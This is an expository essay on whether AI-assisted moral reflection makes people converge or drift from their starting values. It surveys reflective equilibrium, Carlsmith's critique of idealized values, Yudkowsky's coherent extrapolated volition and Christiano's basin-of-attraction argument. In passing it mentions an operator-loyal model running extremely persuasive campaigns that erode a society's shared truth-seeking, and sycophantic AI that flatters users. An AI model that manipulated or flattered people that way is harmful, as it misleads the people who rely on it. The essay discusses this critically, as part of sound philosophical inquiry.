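# Whether AI-Assisted Moral Deliberation Converges or Drifts from Starting Values

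## What it means for moral deliberation to converge or drift

AI-assisted moral deliberation means working through a moral question with an AI that asks questions, gives information, argues or mediates. The question may be private, such as whether to move a parent into care, or public, such as whether to legalise euthanasia. One person or a citizens' assembly may do it. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, use "deliberation" for structured moral reasoning that seeks well-supported answers by engaging with the relevant reasons, which involves more than asking for a verdict.

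Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that people already go to AI for advice on how they should act, as well as for therapy and political information. Their starting values are the moral judgments and priorities they hold before the deliberation begins. They may finish with the same values, better ones, or ones that would have dismayed them beforehand.

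### The hope that reflection improves the people in charge

The stakes are highest when the person deliberating also directs a powerful AI. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get what they wanted. The definition also doesn't require an AI to correct moral errors, except as part of trying to do what the operator wants. So even if engineers completely solved alignment in this sense, the outcome would still depend on the operator's values. *What are human values* (2024) gives a commercial example in which a model faithful to its operator, under competitive pressure, might develop extremely persuasive campaigns that damage a society's shared means of working out what is true.

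One hope is that reflection with AI would improve the operator. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) rejects the ambitious view that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. A surprising number of people who read the essay's drafts held this view. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* more modestly urges people who train AI systems to examine their own moral views methodically, so that the systems follow a more coherent version of each trainer's morality. This proposal does not require trainers to agree with one another.

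The dictator has to want the answer, though. Forethought distinguishes someone who wants to help the poor and happens to think this is best from someone who wants to do whatever is best and currently thinks that means helping the poor. Only the second person would change course on learning that something else was better. Forethought also notes that politicians tend to pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, and a ruler could choose an AI adviser the same way. A mistake at that level might also become permanent through lock-in, in which a belief or value becomes dominant and very hard to reverse.

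### What the AI contributes

The simplest way an AI can help someone deliberate is to tell them a fact they don't know. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal about what a superintelligent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If Fred is told this, he asks for box B, so his request changes but not his values. Some moral disputes also rest on different beliefs about the facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences for society.

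An AI can also be non-directive, meaning that it is instructed to question users and structure their thinking without arguing for a conclusion, as Socrates arguably did with his pupils. Or it can argue, as does CONSIDER, the Oxford prototype that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe. CONSIDER confronts users with an opposing opinion written by a language model, to make them clearer about their own values whether or not they change their minds. A sycophantic AI also takes a side, but it takes the user's, tending to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or candour.

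AI can mediate group deliberation. The Habermas Machine uses language models to find common ground. It drafts a statement of the group's collective view, then revises it, taking the minority's objections into account.

The remaining form of help does not exist yet. Forethought expects that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought, with different starting points and methods. The AI would then do most of the deliberating, and the person would receive the findings. An essay in Forethought's newsletter goes further and proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose own values shift as they reflect.

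### What reflection is supposed to reach

Moral philosophers' standard account of how reflection should go comes mainly from John Rawls. It aims at reflective equilibrium, a stable fit between judgments about cases and general principles, reached by adjusting each to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with considered judgments, which are those made when well informed, calm and without a stake in the result. Suppose someone thinks that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle "let five die if saving them requires killing one" fits the judgments about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.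 The method permits the person either to drop that judgment or to look for another principle. In the narrow version of the method, starting judgments change only a little. The wide version also considers rival principles, arguments and background theories, and it allows a complete change of mind.

Idealized values are what a person would value after some improvement, such as full information or long reflection. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would look back on the plan in horror, so his idealized values don't include killing Steve. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to act on a version of idealized values for all humanity, based on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people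 we wished we were". People disagree about which improvements to include and who should choose them.

Moral realism, in the version that bears on convergence, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes moral realists as sharing only the view that a claim such as "Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise" purports to report a fact, and that at least some such claims are true. Only some accounts add that these truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they don't, two people who agree after long reflection can both be wrong, just as two astronomers can.

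Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists three forms of it. Noncognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes and do not state facts. Error theorists hold that moral sentences are meant to state facts but fail, because there are no facts of the right kind. Non-objectivists hold that there are moral facts but that they depend on minds. The line between non-objectivism and realism is blurry, since whether an act is wrong usually depends on something mental, such as the agent's intention or the victim's pain, as the encyclopedia also notes. An anti-realist can still call some values better than others, but has to mean something like better informed, or more coherent by the person's own standards. Whether people would end up agreeing is a separate question, and realists and anti-realists tend to predict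 different answers.

### Three measurements under one word

Convergence means that different people end closer together than they began. People also use the word for a single person, when different opening arguments push repeated runs of the same reflection apart and the runs then come back together. Neither sense measures how far a person has moved from their starting point, though people sometimes assume that reflection that converges must have left it behind. The distance between people, each person's distance from where they started, and the spread across repeated runs of one person's reflection are separate quantities.

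Take the statement "people in rich countries have a duty to give away a tenth of their income", with 1 for complete rejection and 9 for complete acceptance. Three people start at 2, 5 and 8. They deliberate, and any of these might happen:

| Positions | Average gap between two people | Average movement from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 (start) | 4.0 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 3.0 |
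| 1, 5, 9 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

The group that ends at 8, 8, 8 has converged completely, but one member crossed most of the scale to get there. Members of the group that ends at 1, 5, 9 moved the least, yet they are further apart than when they started. People can also move without changing the average gap. If the people at 2 and 8 swapped places, each would move six points and the average gap would still be 4. The group's mean, the easiest number for an experiment to report, is 5 at the start, after the polite compromise and after the split.

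None of this measures the spread of end points one person could reach, because each person has deliberated only once. Suppose the person who started at 5 could have the conversation four times, each time with no memory of the others and with the arguments in a different order. If they ended at 5, 5, 6 and 4, the order would hardly matter. If they ended at 2, 8, 3 and 7, the average would still be 5, but each result would depend largely on the order. Real people remember their first conversation, so a researcher has to approximate the test by randomly assigning similar people to different orders. An AI that simulates someone's reflection could run the test directly, but the results would be only as accurate as the simulation.

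Yudkowsky had already given rough names to some of these ideas. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's idealized values are, and "coherence" is strong agreement between many people's idealized values. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the idealized values to the person's present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with them; at a medium distance, they would seem obvious only after extended education and argument; at a long distance, the person would find them incomprehensible. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only when one does not have it.

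A person drifts when they move away from their starting values in a way their reasons do not explain. A change in position alone does not show this. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues consider someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a short talk with an AI. That person may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to a fluent and confident machine, and the three-point change would look the same in each case. One partial check is to see whether the person moves back when the reason is withdrawn. For example, someone who was following reasons should move back after learning that the statistic that persuaded them is false.

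*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) reports a computer model in which reflection usually led an agent to a single end point, but usually not the same one as another agent's. Each agent starts with commitments about seven abstract sentences connected by a random set of arguments, then adjusts its commitments and a theory in turn to raise a score. The score gives a weight of 0.55 to the fit between theory and commitments, 0.35 to the theory's simplicity and scope, and 0.10 to faithfulness to the starting commitments. Of 13,621 starting positions that reached a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one. But among 2,444 pairs of agents who faced the same arguments and each had a single end point, only 648 pairs (27%) shared that end point.

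The agents did get closer, however. When Freivogel asked only whether two agents' positions could be combined without contradiction, the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after. This is convergence in the ordinary sense, though most pairs still conflicted. The agents never talked to each other and the arguments had no moral content, so the difference between the two kinds of agreement is useful, but the percentages should not be applied to people.

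A good score on all three measurements would still not show that anyone's values had improved. Three people at 8 may have found the truth, or the same AI may have persuaded them all. Forethought recalls that the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. They do agree, whatever one thinks of how that agreement came about. Stability is no better as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone with an unshakeable commitment to killing at random, who could adjust every other belief to fit it and reach a perfect equilibrium. Defenders of the method answer that a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism could follow scientific procedure and still reach absurd findings, and that nobody blames the procedure. That seems a fair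 defence of the method, but it concedes that the result depends on the commitments a person starts with.

### Four places reflection can lead

Deliberation can lead people to shared values or to better ones, and these need different evidence. Evidence for shared values is that people who disagreed at first move closer together, even when the arguments come in a different order or from a different source. Evidence for better values is that people have dropped false beliefs, contradict themselves less, and still hold the new view after hearing the best case against it. A moral realist will also want the view to be true, which no rating scale measures.

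**Entrenchment** occurs when reflection leaves the starting view in place and makes it firmer or more extreme. The people who went from 2 to 1 and from 8 to 9 are examples. So is someone who stays at 8 but becomes certain, so a study has to record confidence as well as position, or it will miss cases where nothing seems to change. Entrenchment is not always a failure. John Stuart Mill, on whose ideas Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base their design, thought that arguing with a wholly mistaken opponent deepens one's understanding of one's own position. Someone who holds a view more firmly and can now state the other side's case is different from someone who has only heard their own view repeated.

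Moral deliberation is **path-dependent** when its end point changes with the order, framing or source of the considerations a person encounters. The evidence for this is that people who start with similar values end up with different ones after receiving the same material presented differently. A before-and-after study in which everyone has the same conversation cannot detect path dependence and may well report its effects as convergence.

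Conclusions are **idiosyncratic** when each person's reflection is repeatable but different people reach different conclusions, even from the same starting values. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who begin with the same principles and consider the same cases until an intuition clashes with a principle. Tweedledee ignores the intuition, while Tweedledum rewrites the principle. They could also have postponed the case or become more tolerant of exceptions. Both have applied the method correctly, but their views may never converge again. Repeating the deliberation would distinguish idiosyncrasy from path dependence. Tweedledee's conclusion is idiosyncratic if he sides with the principle every time, and path-dependent if his choice varies with something like what he happened to read that morning.

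## Which kind of reflection would reveal a person's real values

Tweedledee and Tweedledum each reflected without making a mistake and ended up with different values. One person can have the same problem if two good ways of reflecting would lead them to different values. Someone who wants to act on their idealized values then has to say which way of reflecting counts, and why.

### Value as what an improved self would want

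This question matters a great deal for one popular theory in ethics, which holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an improved version of that person would value it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "idealizing subjectivism" in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). The theory had been roughly Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, but the essay explains why it now seems to Carlsmith much less useful than its supporters hope.

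According to idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable for a person because an improved version of that person would value it. A moral realist can agree that a fully informed person would value the right things, since they would have learned which things are valuable. An idealizing subjectivist thinks the improved person has discovered no such fact, and that their attitudes are what make the thing valuable, but only for the person they are an improved version of.

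Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposed one judge for everybody, an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine anyone's experience, and is impartial. An act is right if this observer would approve of it. Other theories give each person their own judge. The philosopher Peter Railton's is among the best known, and Metapsychology's review of his book *Facts, Values, and Norms* quotes its central thought experiment. An actual person, A, becomes A+ by gaining full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ is then asked what he would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 explain why theorists ask for the informed self's advice. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already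 knows and would not bother.

Defining a person's real values through reflection is attractive because it allows for people being wrong about their own values, which would be impossible if value were simply whatever a person wants at the moment. Carlsmith gives several examples. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no experiences. Cindy wants to raise average wellbeing, but would switch to raising the total if she learned what odd conclusions the average leads to. Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy the suit instead of giving money that would save a distant child, and that the two cases are morally the same. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer, but wishes she didn't want this.

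An obvious objection to the theory is that a person whose fully informed and coherent self wanted as much suffering as possible would be making no mistake, relative to their own values, in pursuing it. Carlsmith accepts that some cases like this are possible and looks for other problems with the theory.

### Extrapolating a whole species

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, applies the idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". He includes the last condition because a forecast of someone maturing alone in a padded cell would leave out the social influences that make people nicer. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes agree, weighing how strong and clear they are as well as how many people share them. A weak and confused preference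 among 60% of people might therefore lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes this as superposing the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach and finding what has the most coherent support among them. How much support anything would have depends on whether different people would agree after reflection.

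Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that the extrapolation proposal has a different purpose from Railton's theory. A theory that defines a person's good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Extrapolation is meant to help an AI find out what people value, so it can be worth using even if it is wrong in some cases.

But somebody has to design the tool. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns facts about a person into an account of their wishes "the dynamic", and warns that giving a procedure this name doesn't prove that it does this. A programmer could give the same name to a process that imagines a person replaced by a potted plant and reads the person's wishes from the waving leaves. That process is easy to reject, but a designer would find it much harder to choose among procedures that all seem reasonable.

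### Why nobody can just hold the values constant

A natural suggestion is that reflection should improve everything about a person except their values. Carlsmith imagines a robot, Clippy, with a slot for its utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how much the agent wants it. Clippy's programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in the slot. Engineers could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and intelligent, then check the slot to confirm that it still wanted paperclips. If people had such a slot, good reflection would leave its contents unchanged. People would also hardly need reflection to discover their values, since anyone could read them in the slot.

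Carlsmith assumes that people have no separate component that holds their values. Yudkowsky wrote in *Collective Volition* (2004), a message to a mailing list, that humans do not run on expected utility at all. Their beliefs, desires, habits and ways of thinking are tangled together. Idealizing subjectivists apply a procedure to this tangle and count the result as the person's values. Until some procedure has run, there are no definite values to compare the result with, so they can't reject a procedure for having changed the person's values. Yet they have to reject some procedures, because enough rewiring would make anyone want to eat as many bricks as possible, and nobody thinks this would reveal the person's real values.

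The procedures that philosophers recommend, such as reflecting with "full information," may also produce someone very strange. Carlsmith doubts that anything like a human being could have full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" presents his ideal world, which is full of tiny mirror-like machines bouncing light around in complex patterns. He can't explain the appeal to the ordinary Joe, but says it is a bit like happiness and perhaps a bit like abstract jazz. Asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no.

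Suppose Joe can create either a world full of happy puppies or a world favored by Galaxy Joe, the version of himself that a process of reflection would produce. Galaxy Joe says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He may see something precious that Joe can't yet see, or he may have become so alien that his origins in Joe's psychology no longer matter. Joe would agree with him after going through the same process, but that doesn't settle which is true, since Joe would also want to eat bricks if he were rewired to want that.

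### Telling insight from manipulation

More ordinary influences raise the same doubt. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist is dismayed to learn that it would do the same to them. They would call the book brainwashing now, but after reading it they would say it had shown them a better way to live.

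In another case, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, people spend time in a machine that produces bliss and come to regard doing so as the highest good. Their view changes because their brains receive very strong reward signals, but travel, good food and love produce the same kind of signals. The users may have an addiction that they endorse, or they may have learned how good bliss is.

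When an orator persuades someone that two plus two is five, we can tell that something went wrong because the sum is wrong. A subjectivist needs another way to recognize bad influence on values. Carlsmith, again with thanks to Shulman, discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. By this test, an orator who can convince people of anything is a poor guide to what to believe, and so is an AI that could talk the same person into either side of a moral question.

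The test is a useful warning sign, but it flags some influences it shouldn't. People become attached to their families and home towns, and would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere, yet few regard these attachments as the result of manipulation. A subjectivist also can't use the usual justification for the test, which is that persuasion that works for any content is normally suspect because it doesn't track the truth. Under subjectivism, there is no independent truth about values to track. The test also misses the novel, which would not have the same effect if its message were replaced with an arbitrary one.

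Other tests do no better with these cases. The novel makes no false claims, so nobody can correct one to see whether the reader changes back. Readers approve of the change afterwards, so checking for later approval doesn't expose it. Requiring approval beforehand would exclude the novel, but also any argument for a conclusion the person currently dislikes, and some of those arguments might be good. Treating a change as suspicious if it fails several tests seems a sensible precaution, though someone would still have to decide how many failures were too many.

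### Procedures that do not depend on the person's approval

Carlsmith considers whether some way of reflecting might have authority regardless of what the person thinks of it. Reflecting with full information is the most promising candidate, but the philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why a subjectivist should want to improve anyone's desires.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) presents Enoch's argument using the example of a watch. People put a fresh battery in a watch so that it will show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, the desires they already have should be enough. Improving those desires makes sense if they are meant to track some independent value, which subjectivists say does not exist.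 Otherwise, improving them looks like a way to get the answers the theorist already wanted.

Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, namely what each option would actually be like. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants a marriage she has falsely imagined, not the marriage as it would really be. Information makes desires more truly about their objects, and a subjectivist can care about that without believing in independent values. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organisers have people cleanse their palates, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions make sense even though nobody knows in advance which flavour a taster likes best, and the best flavour is simply the one the taster likes best.

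This seems a good answer for cases like the marriage, and for Alfred, who would stop caring about the robot's happiness if he knew what it was. It helps much less with the others. Harriet may know exactly what her colleague's suffering would be like, and Giovanni may already know the facts about suits and drowning children. Carlsmith similarly says that people who find idealization attractive may be thinking mainly of simple mistakes about means, whereas the difficult part is resolving a person's internal conflicts. Sobel's argument concerns wellbeing and defends giving people an accurate forecast, not every improvement a philosopher might want to add. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, rejects even this defence. Dorsey argues that subjectivism does require idealization, but that most subjectivists have misunderstood which kind.

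Accurately forecasting a whole life is also harder than arranging an ice cream tasting. Sobel had earlier argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience a kiss as a person who has never been kissed would. An imaginary judge might avoid this bias by living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 list several of Sobel's doubts. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the judge mad. A judge who had become used to perfection might also decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

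The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. A person has to be capable of sympathy to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and may have to be obtuse to appreciate a life of determined obtuseness. A judge who could fully appreciate both might have no personality left with which to prefer either. The person being advised may also not care what the judge thinks. Someone without empathy need not be moved by the wishes of an empathetic self, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to. Norlin suggests that a theory could require only the information that the person is capable of taking in, and thinks Rosati might accept this. The judge would then be more recognisable, but would still not know some facts.

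Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarizes Sobel's earlier argument and objects that it demands a judge who never errs, which no agent following any ethical theory could be. This reply is strong for someone who wants a good adviser, but it doesn't help much if the judge's verdict is supposed to *constitute* the person's good, because the theory then has to explain what the judge could be wrong about.

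### Order, weight and voting rules

Even someone who could learn all the facts would have to learn them in some order. Carlsmith worries that learning X before Y, or having one experience before another, could lead to very different values. This happens in ordinary life. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. Experiments can measure order effects on particular judgments, but Carlsmith worries that some would remain even at the end of an ideal process, when there would be nothing left to learn that could correct them.

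Facts also leave a person's conflicts unresolved. If what someone already knows about the world doesn't determine what they should want for its own sake, it isn't clear why knowing everything else would. They would still have to decide whether to trust an intuition or a principle, and different versions of reflective equilibrium would lead to different choices. Freivogel's computer model assigns a numerical weight to each of the method's aims, but nothing outside the model requires any particular weights. Even with fixed weights, some starting positions could lead to more than one equilibrium.

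One reply is to use the standards of reasoning that work in physics or mathematics, where there are right answers to check. Carlsmith isn't persuaded. If simplicity is a virtue in science because the truth tends to be simple, that reason doesn't carry over to a subject that, on this theory, has no independent truth.

Another proposal is to let many versions of a person decide together. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe a parliament, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose members are simulations of one person that start at different times in their life and develop along different paths. The members vote and trade with one another, which combines conflicting advice from different selves without requiring any member to live every life. But someone has to choose the members, and if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane, a random selection could produce a mostly insane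 parliament. Someone also has to choose the voting rules, and Carlsmith doubts that there is a best set that anyone could identify without already making some judgments about what matters. Requiring the improved self to be calm or empathetic also depends on such judgments, because an enraged person and a calm one may want different things, and the facts alone don't determine which of them to trust.

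### Procedures that the person already favours

If nothing outside the person determines which procedure is right, perhaps the person's own preferences do. Yudkowsky's formula includes the condition that an AI should extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". The procedure could then be quiet thought for someone who trusts it more than heated argument, or a parliament for someone who prefers that. This fits the spirit of subjectivism well, but Carlsmith finds three problems with it.

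People may be as confused about procedures as about everything else. Someone torn between two ways of reflecting can't resolve the conflict by reflecting in the best way, just as a committee that disagrees about voting systems can't settle the matter by voting under the best system. Carlsmith thinks it is a large assumption that each person is already running a definite procedure for working out their values, which only needs time to finish. If you ask Bob in different situations what sort of parliament to set up, his answers may depend on the weather, his breakfast or what he has been reading. His answer about which of these situations best represents his real plan may depend on the same things.

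It is also unclear why a person's attitudes about procedures should overrule their other attitudes. Harriet, for example, wants her colleague to suffer and also wants not to have that desire. Most people hope the second desire wins, but it is not obvious that a desire has more authority because it is about another desire. The same question arises if satisfying a preference for consistency means giving up something the person loves.

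The approach also implies that people can't be wrong about how to reflect. Someone who endorses a method and then discovers that it would make them give up a value they cherish might reasonably take this as evidence against the method. The approach doesn't allow this, because their current endorsement has already settled the matter. Other people would choose methods that kept them permanently ignorant, or would happily look at a whirling pattern that reprogrammed them. The approach also implies that a ruler who sincerely endorsed consulting only an AI that shared the ruler's worldview would be reflecting correctly. Many people would want to object that the ruler wouldn't choose this method after becoming wiser.

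### Procedures that an improved self would favour

Under that objection, the right procedure is the one the person would choose if they were idealized, rather than the one their present attitudes favor. But we then need to know how to idealize them, and if the answer is "in the way they would choose if they were idealized", the definition is circular.

One possible test of a procedure is whether someone who has been through it would choose it again, but almost any procedure can pass. If a procedure turned a person into someone who cares only about paperclips, they could approve of it because it led them to pursue what they now think matters. The readers of the egoist novel and the users of the bliss machine would give similar endorsements. Such approval shows that the procedure fits the person's final values, but not whether either fits the person who began.

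Someone else could check each step. In Carlsmith's example, ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and no copy takes a step in reasoning unless another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. But one could equally ask for a hundred copies, a billion years, or another group to check the checkers. Every check involves steps of its own, which could also be mistaken. The checking must either stop somewhere, leaving the last step unchecked, or go on forever, so that the first copy can never take a step.

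This regress is a problem for subjectivists who define what is valuable as whatever an ideal process would settle on, because for every process it seems possible to describe a better one that might overturn its conclusions. It is much less of a problem for someone choosing an adviser to help with a decision, who needs only one that is better than the available alternatives, including their own unaided judgment.

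### Small steps, vagueness and partial agreement

These difficulties would matter less if every reasonable order of learning and every parliament led a person to the same values, because nobody would then need to choose between them. Carlsmith allows that this might happen but sees no reason to assume it.

Paul Christiano's reply, in a comment on the essay, doesn't depend on them converging. Christiano agrees that an idealized self's judgment doesn't work well as a definition of what is good, but thinks it can usefully guide people who are in a bad position to work out what is good directly, perhaps because they are busy avoiding catastrophe or competing with one another. They can imagine a version of themselves without those pressures and trust that version to decide how to improve further. The process moves in small steps, with each version approving the next. Another reader pointed out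 that the earliest steps can be mundane. A philosopher who is cold, tired and distracted should probably deal with that before attempting a hard problem.

In practice, this answers the regress, because the person doesn't have to specify the final process, only someone slightly better placed than they are to choose the next step. It also avoids the easiest kind of self-approval, because the self who existed before the change has to approve it. But it does not guarantee that the first self would approve of the fiftieth, since a series of small changes could lead to galaxy Joe even if each looked fine from the step before. Christiano does not claim otherwise. On his account, the method loses much of its value once the most obvious and urgent problems are fixed, and people then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. Even the simple early steps involve values, since people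 have conflicting desires, and the order in which they deal with them can change which desires end up in control.

Other replies accept that there may be no single end point. The phrase "what I would want on reflection" may be vague but still useful, like the word "bald", which applies to some people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. A commenter on Gwern's summary applied this to choices between lives. If some of a person's well-informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither is better for that person, and a theory shouldn't have to rank them.

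A person's idealized selves may disagree on most things but still agree on some. Carlsmith doubts that many of a person's plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats. If none would, then doing so is a mistake by that person's standards, whichever reflection procedure is best. The idealized selves might also agree that any of them would create a better world than the present self would without further thought. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting system may all reject one under which everybody loses.

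Yudkowsky's proposal already relies on partial agreement of this kind, and requires less of it for warnings than for instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. The harder the extrapolated selves are to understand or predict, the more agreement an AI should need before following a positive instruction, but it should still listen carefully when they say stop. If their wishes become too chaotic to predict, the AI should not guess. An early version would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

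Some people draw the stronger conclusion that everyone should bet on convergence. If the procedures agree, people who ignored them will have missed something important, and if they don't, all the outcomes are equally good. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this argument works only for people who are still unsure what they value. Someone with a firm conviction could lose it to a rather arbitrary procedure, which would be a loss by their present standards. They might prefer a conservative form of reflection that resolves their uncertainties but protects the commitments they are not willing to risk. Carlsmith agreed that conservatism might be reasonable, perhaps even for people who are uncertain. The danger is that it would also protect bad convictions.

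### Carlsmith's own answer

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose their values and can't always defer to a better-informed self. On one version of the theory, the right act is whatever a person would do with full information. If someone who already has full information asks what they should do, the answer is whatever they would do. But what they would do is try to do what they should, so at some point they have to decide. Carlsmith thinks such decisions come up throughout reflection, including when a person chooses what to read, which experiences to have and whom to trust.

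A person can reject the result of idealized reflection even if every procedure converges on it. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset by the thought that his idealized self might be someone like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend would not have to obey. If he would become Voldemort under certain conditions, that is a fact about him, and he can respond by rejecting Voldemort and the parts of himself that would lead there.

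Idealized selves can still be good advisers. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere, watch how different choices turn out and take as long as it likes. It is not much cleverer than he is, which makes it easier to trust. He then imagines the ghost making copies of itself that build a civilization. He wants to know what they come to value, and at first he is strongly inclined to defer to them. As they grow stranger, his confidence fades, and whether they have gone wrong eventually becomes more a matter for him to decide than a fact to discover.

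If this is right, then until a person decides, there may sometimes be no fact about whether a change in their values was insight or drift. The altruist can find out exactly how the egoist novel would change them, and can consult both the self who has read it and the self who hasn't, but this doesn't settle whether to read it.

It remains unclear how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. Carlsmith has no worked-out answer, but notes that these choices at least differ from picking between two identical items, because the person cares about the outcome. One commenter thought some arbitrariness was unavoidable, since everyone starts from instincts and desires they did not choose. Another doubted that people can step back from all their possible advisers and choose freely among them, because their past also shaped whatever they use to choose.

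## Whether better reasoning would lead different people to the same values

How people reflect would matter much less if all good ways of reflecting led everyone to roughly the same values. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that he has been surprised to hear even people with quite anti-realist views predict this. They expect people who reason well to end up agreeing, although they don't think there is a moral truth to discover.

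### Disagreements that an AI could clear up

Much moral disagreement, including disagreement about euthanasia, may rest on different beliefs about the facts. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who both want to benefit the public but may mostly disagree about how to solve social and economic problems. More reliable social science might lead them to agree.

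Other disagreements come from faulty reasoning. Someone might learn that most burglars in a county come from one town and conclude that most people in the town are burglars. Forethought calls an error like this transparent, because the person who made it can see it once someone points it out. An AI could correct both kinds of mistake for anyone who asked.

Some disagreements would remain even if people reasoned better, but perhaps only because humans are bad at philosophy. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. If so, their failure to agree after two thousand years wouldn't show that moral questions have no answers. A superintelligent AI could be more open-minded and less biased than the wisest living philosopher, and it might find arguments that no human would ever have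 thought of.

### A basin around human values

If human values have a "broad basin of attraction", people could start with quite distorted values and still reach the right ones through reflection, just as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, questions an argument of Christiano's. Christiano had argued that an AI willing to accept correction doesn't need to know its overseer's preferences exactly. If it knows them roughly, it can work out that the overseer would want it to know them better, so its errors should shrink. Wei Dai replies that overseers have errors of their own. They may give too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology, admire people for moral certainty, or take no interest in arguments against what they already believe. As an AI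 learns such a person's preferences more accurately, it will learn these errors too, unless the person corrects them along the way. Christiano's argument therefore also needs a basin of attraction around the overseer's real values, meaning that an overseer who starts out somewhat mistaken would tend to move toward them. Wei Dai asks how anyone could find out whether such a basin exists.

One reader guessed that the basin is very narrow in some directions and very wide in others. People can be wrong about many particular questions and recover, provided they keep looking for mistakes in their own reasoning and remove them faster than they add new ones. Someone who has stopped looking cannot recover, however decent their other values are. This did not reassure Wei Dai, who generously estimated that three people in the world were working full time on how to reason about such things. Humanity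 would have to be lucky enough to have a basin that was wide in every direction.

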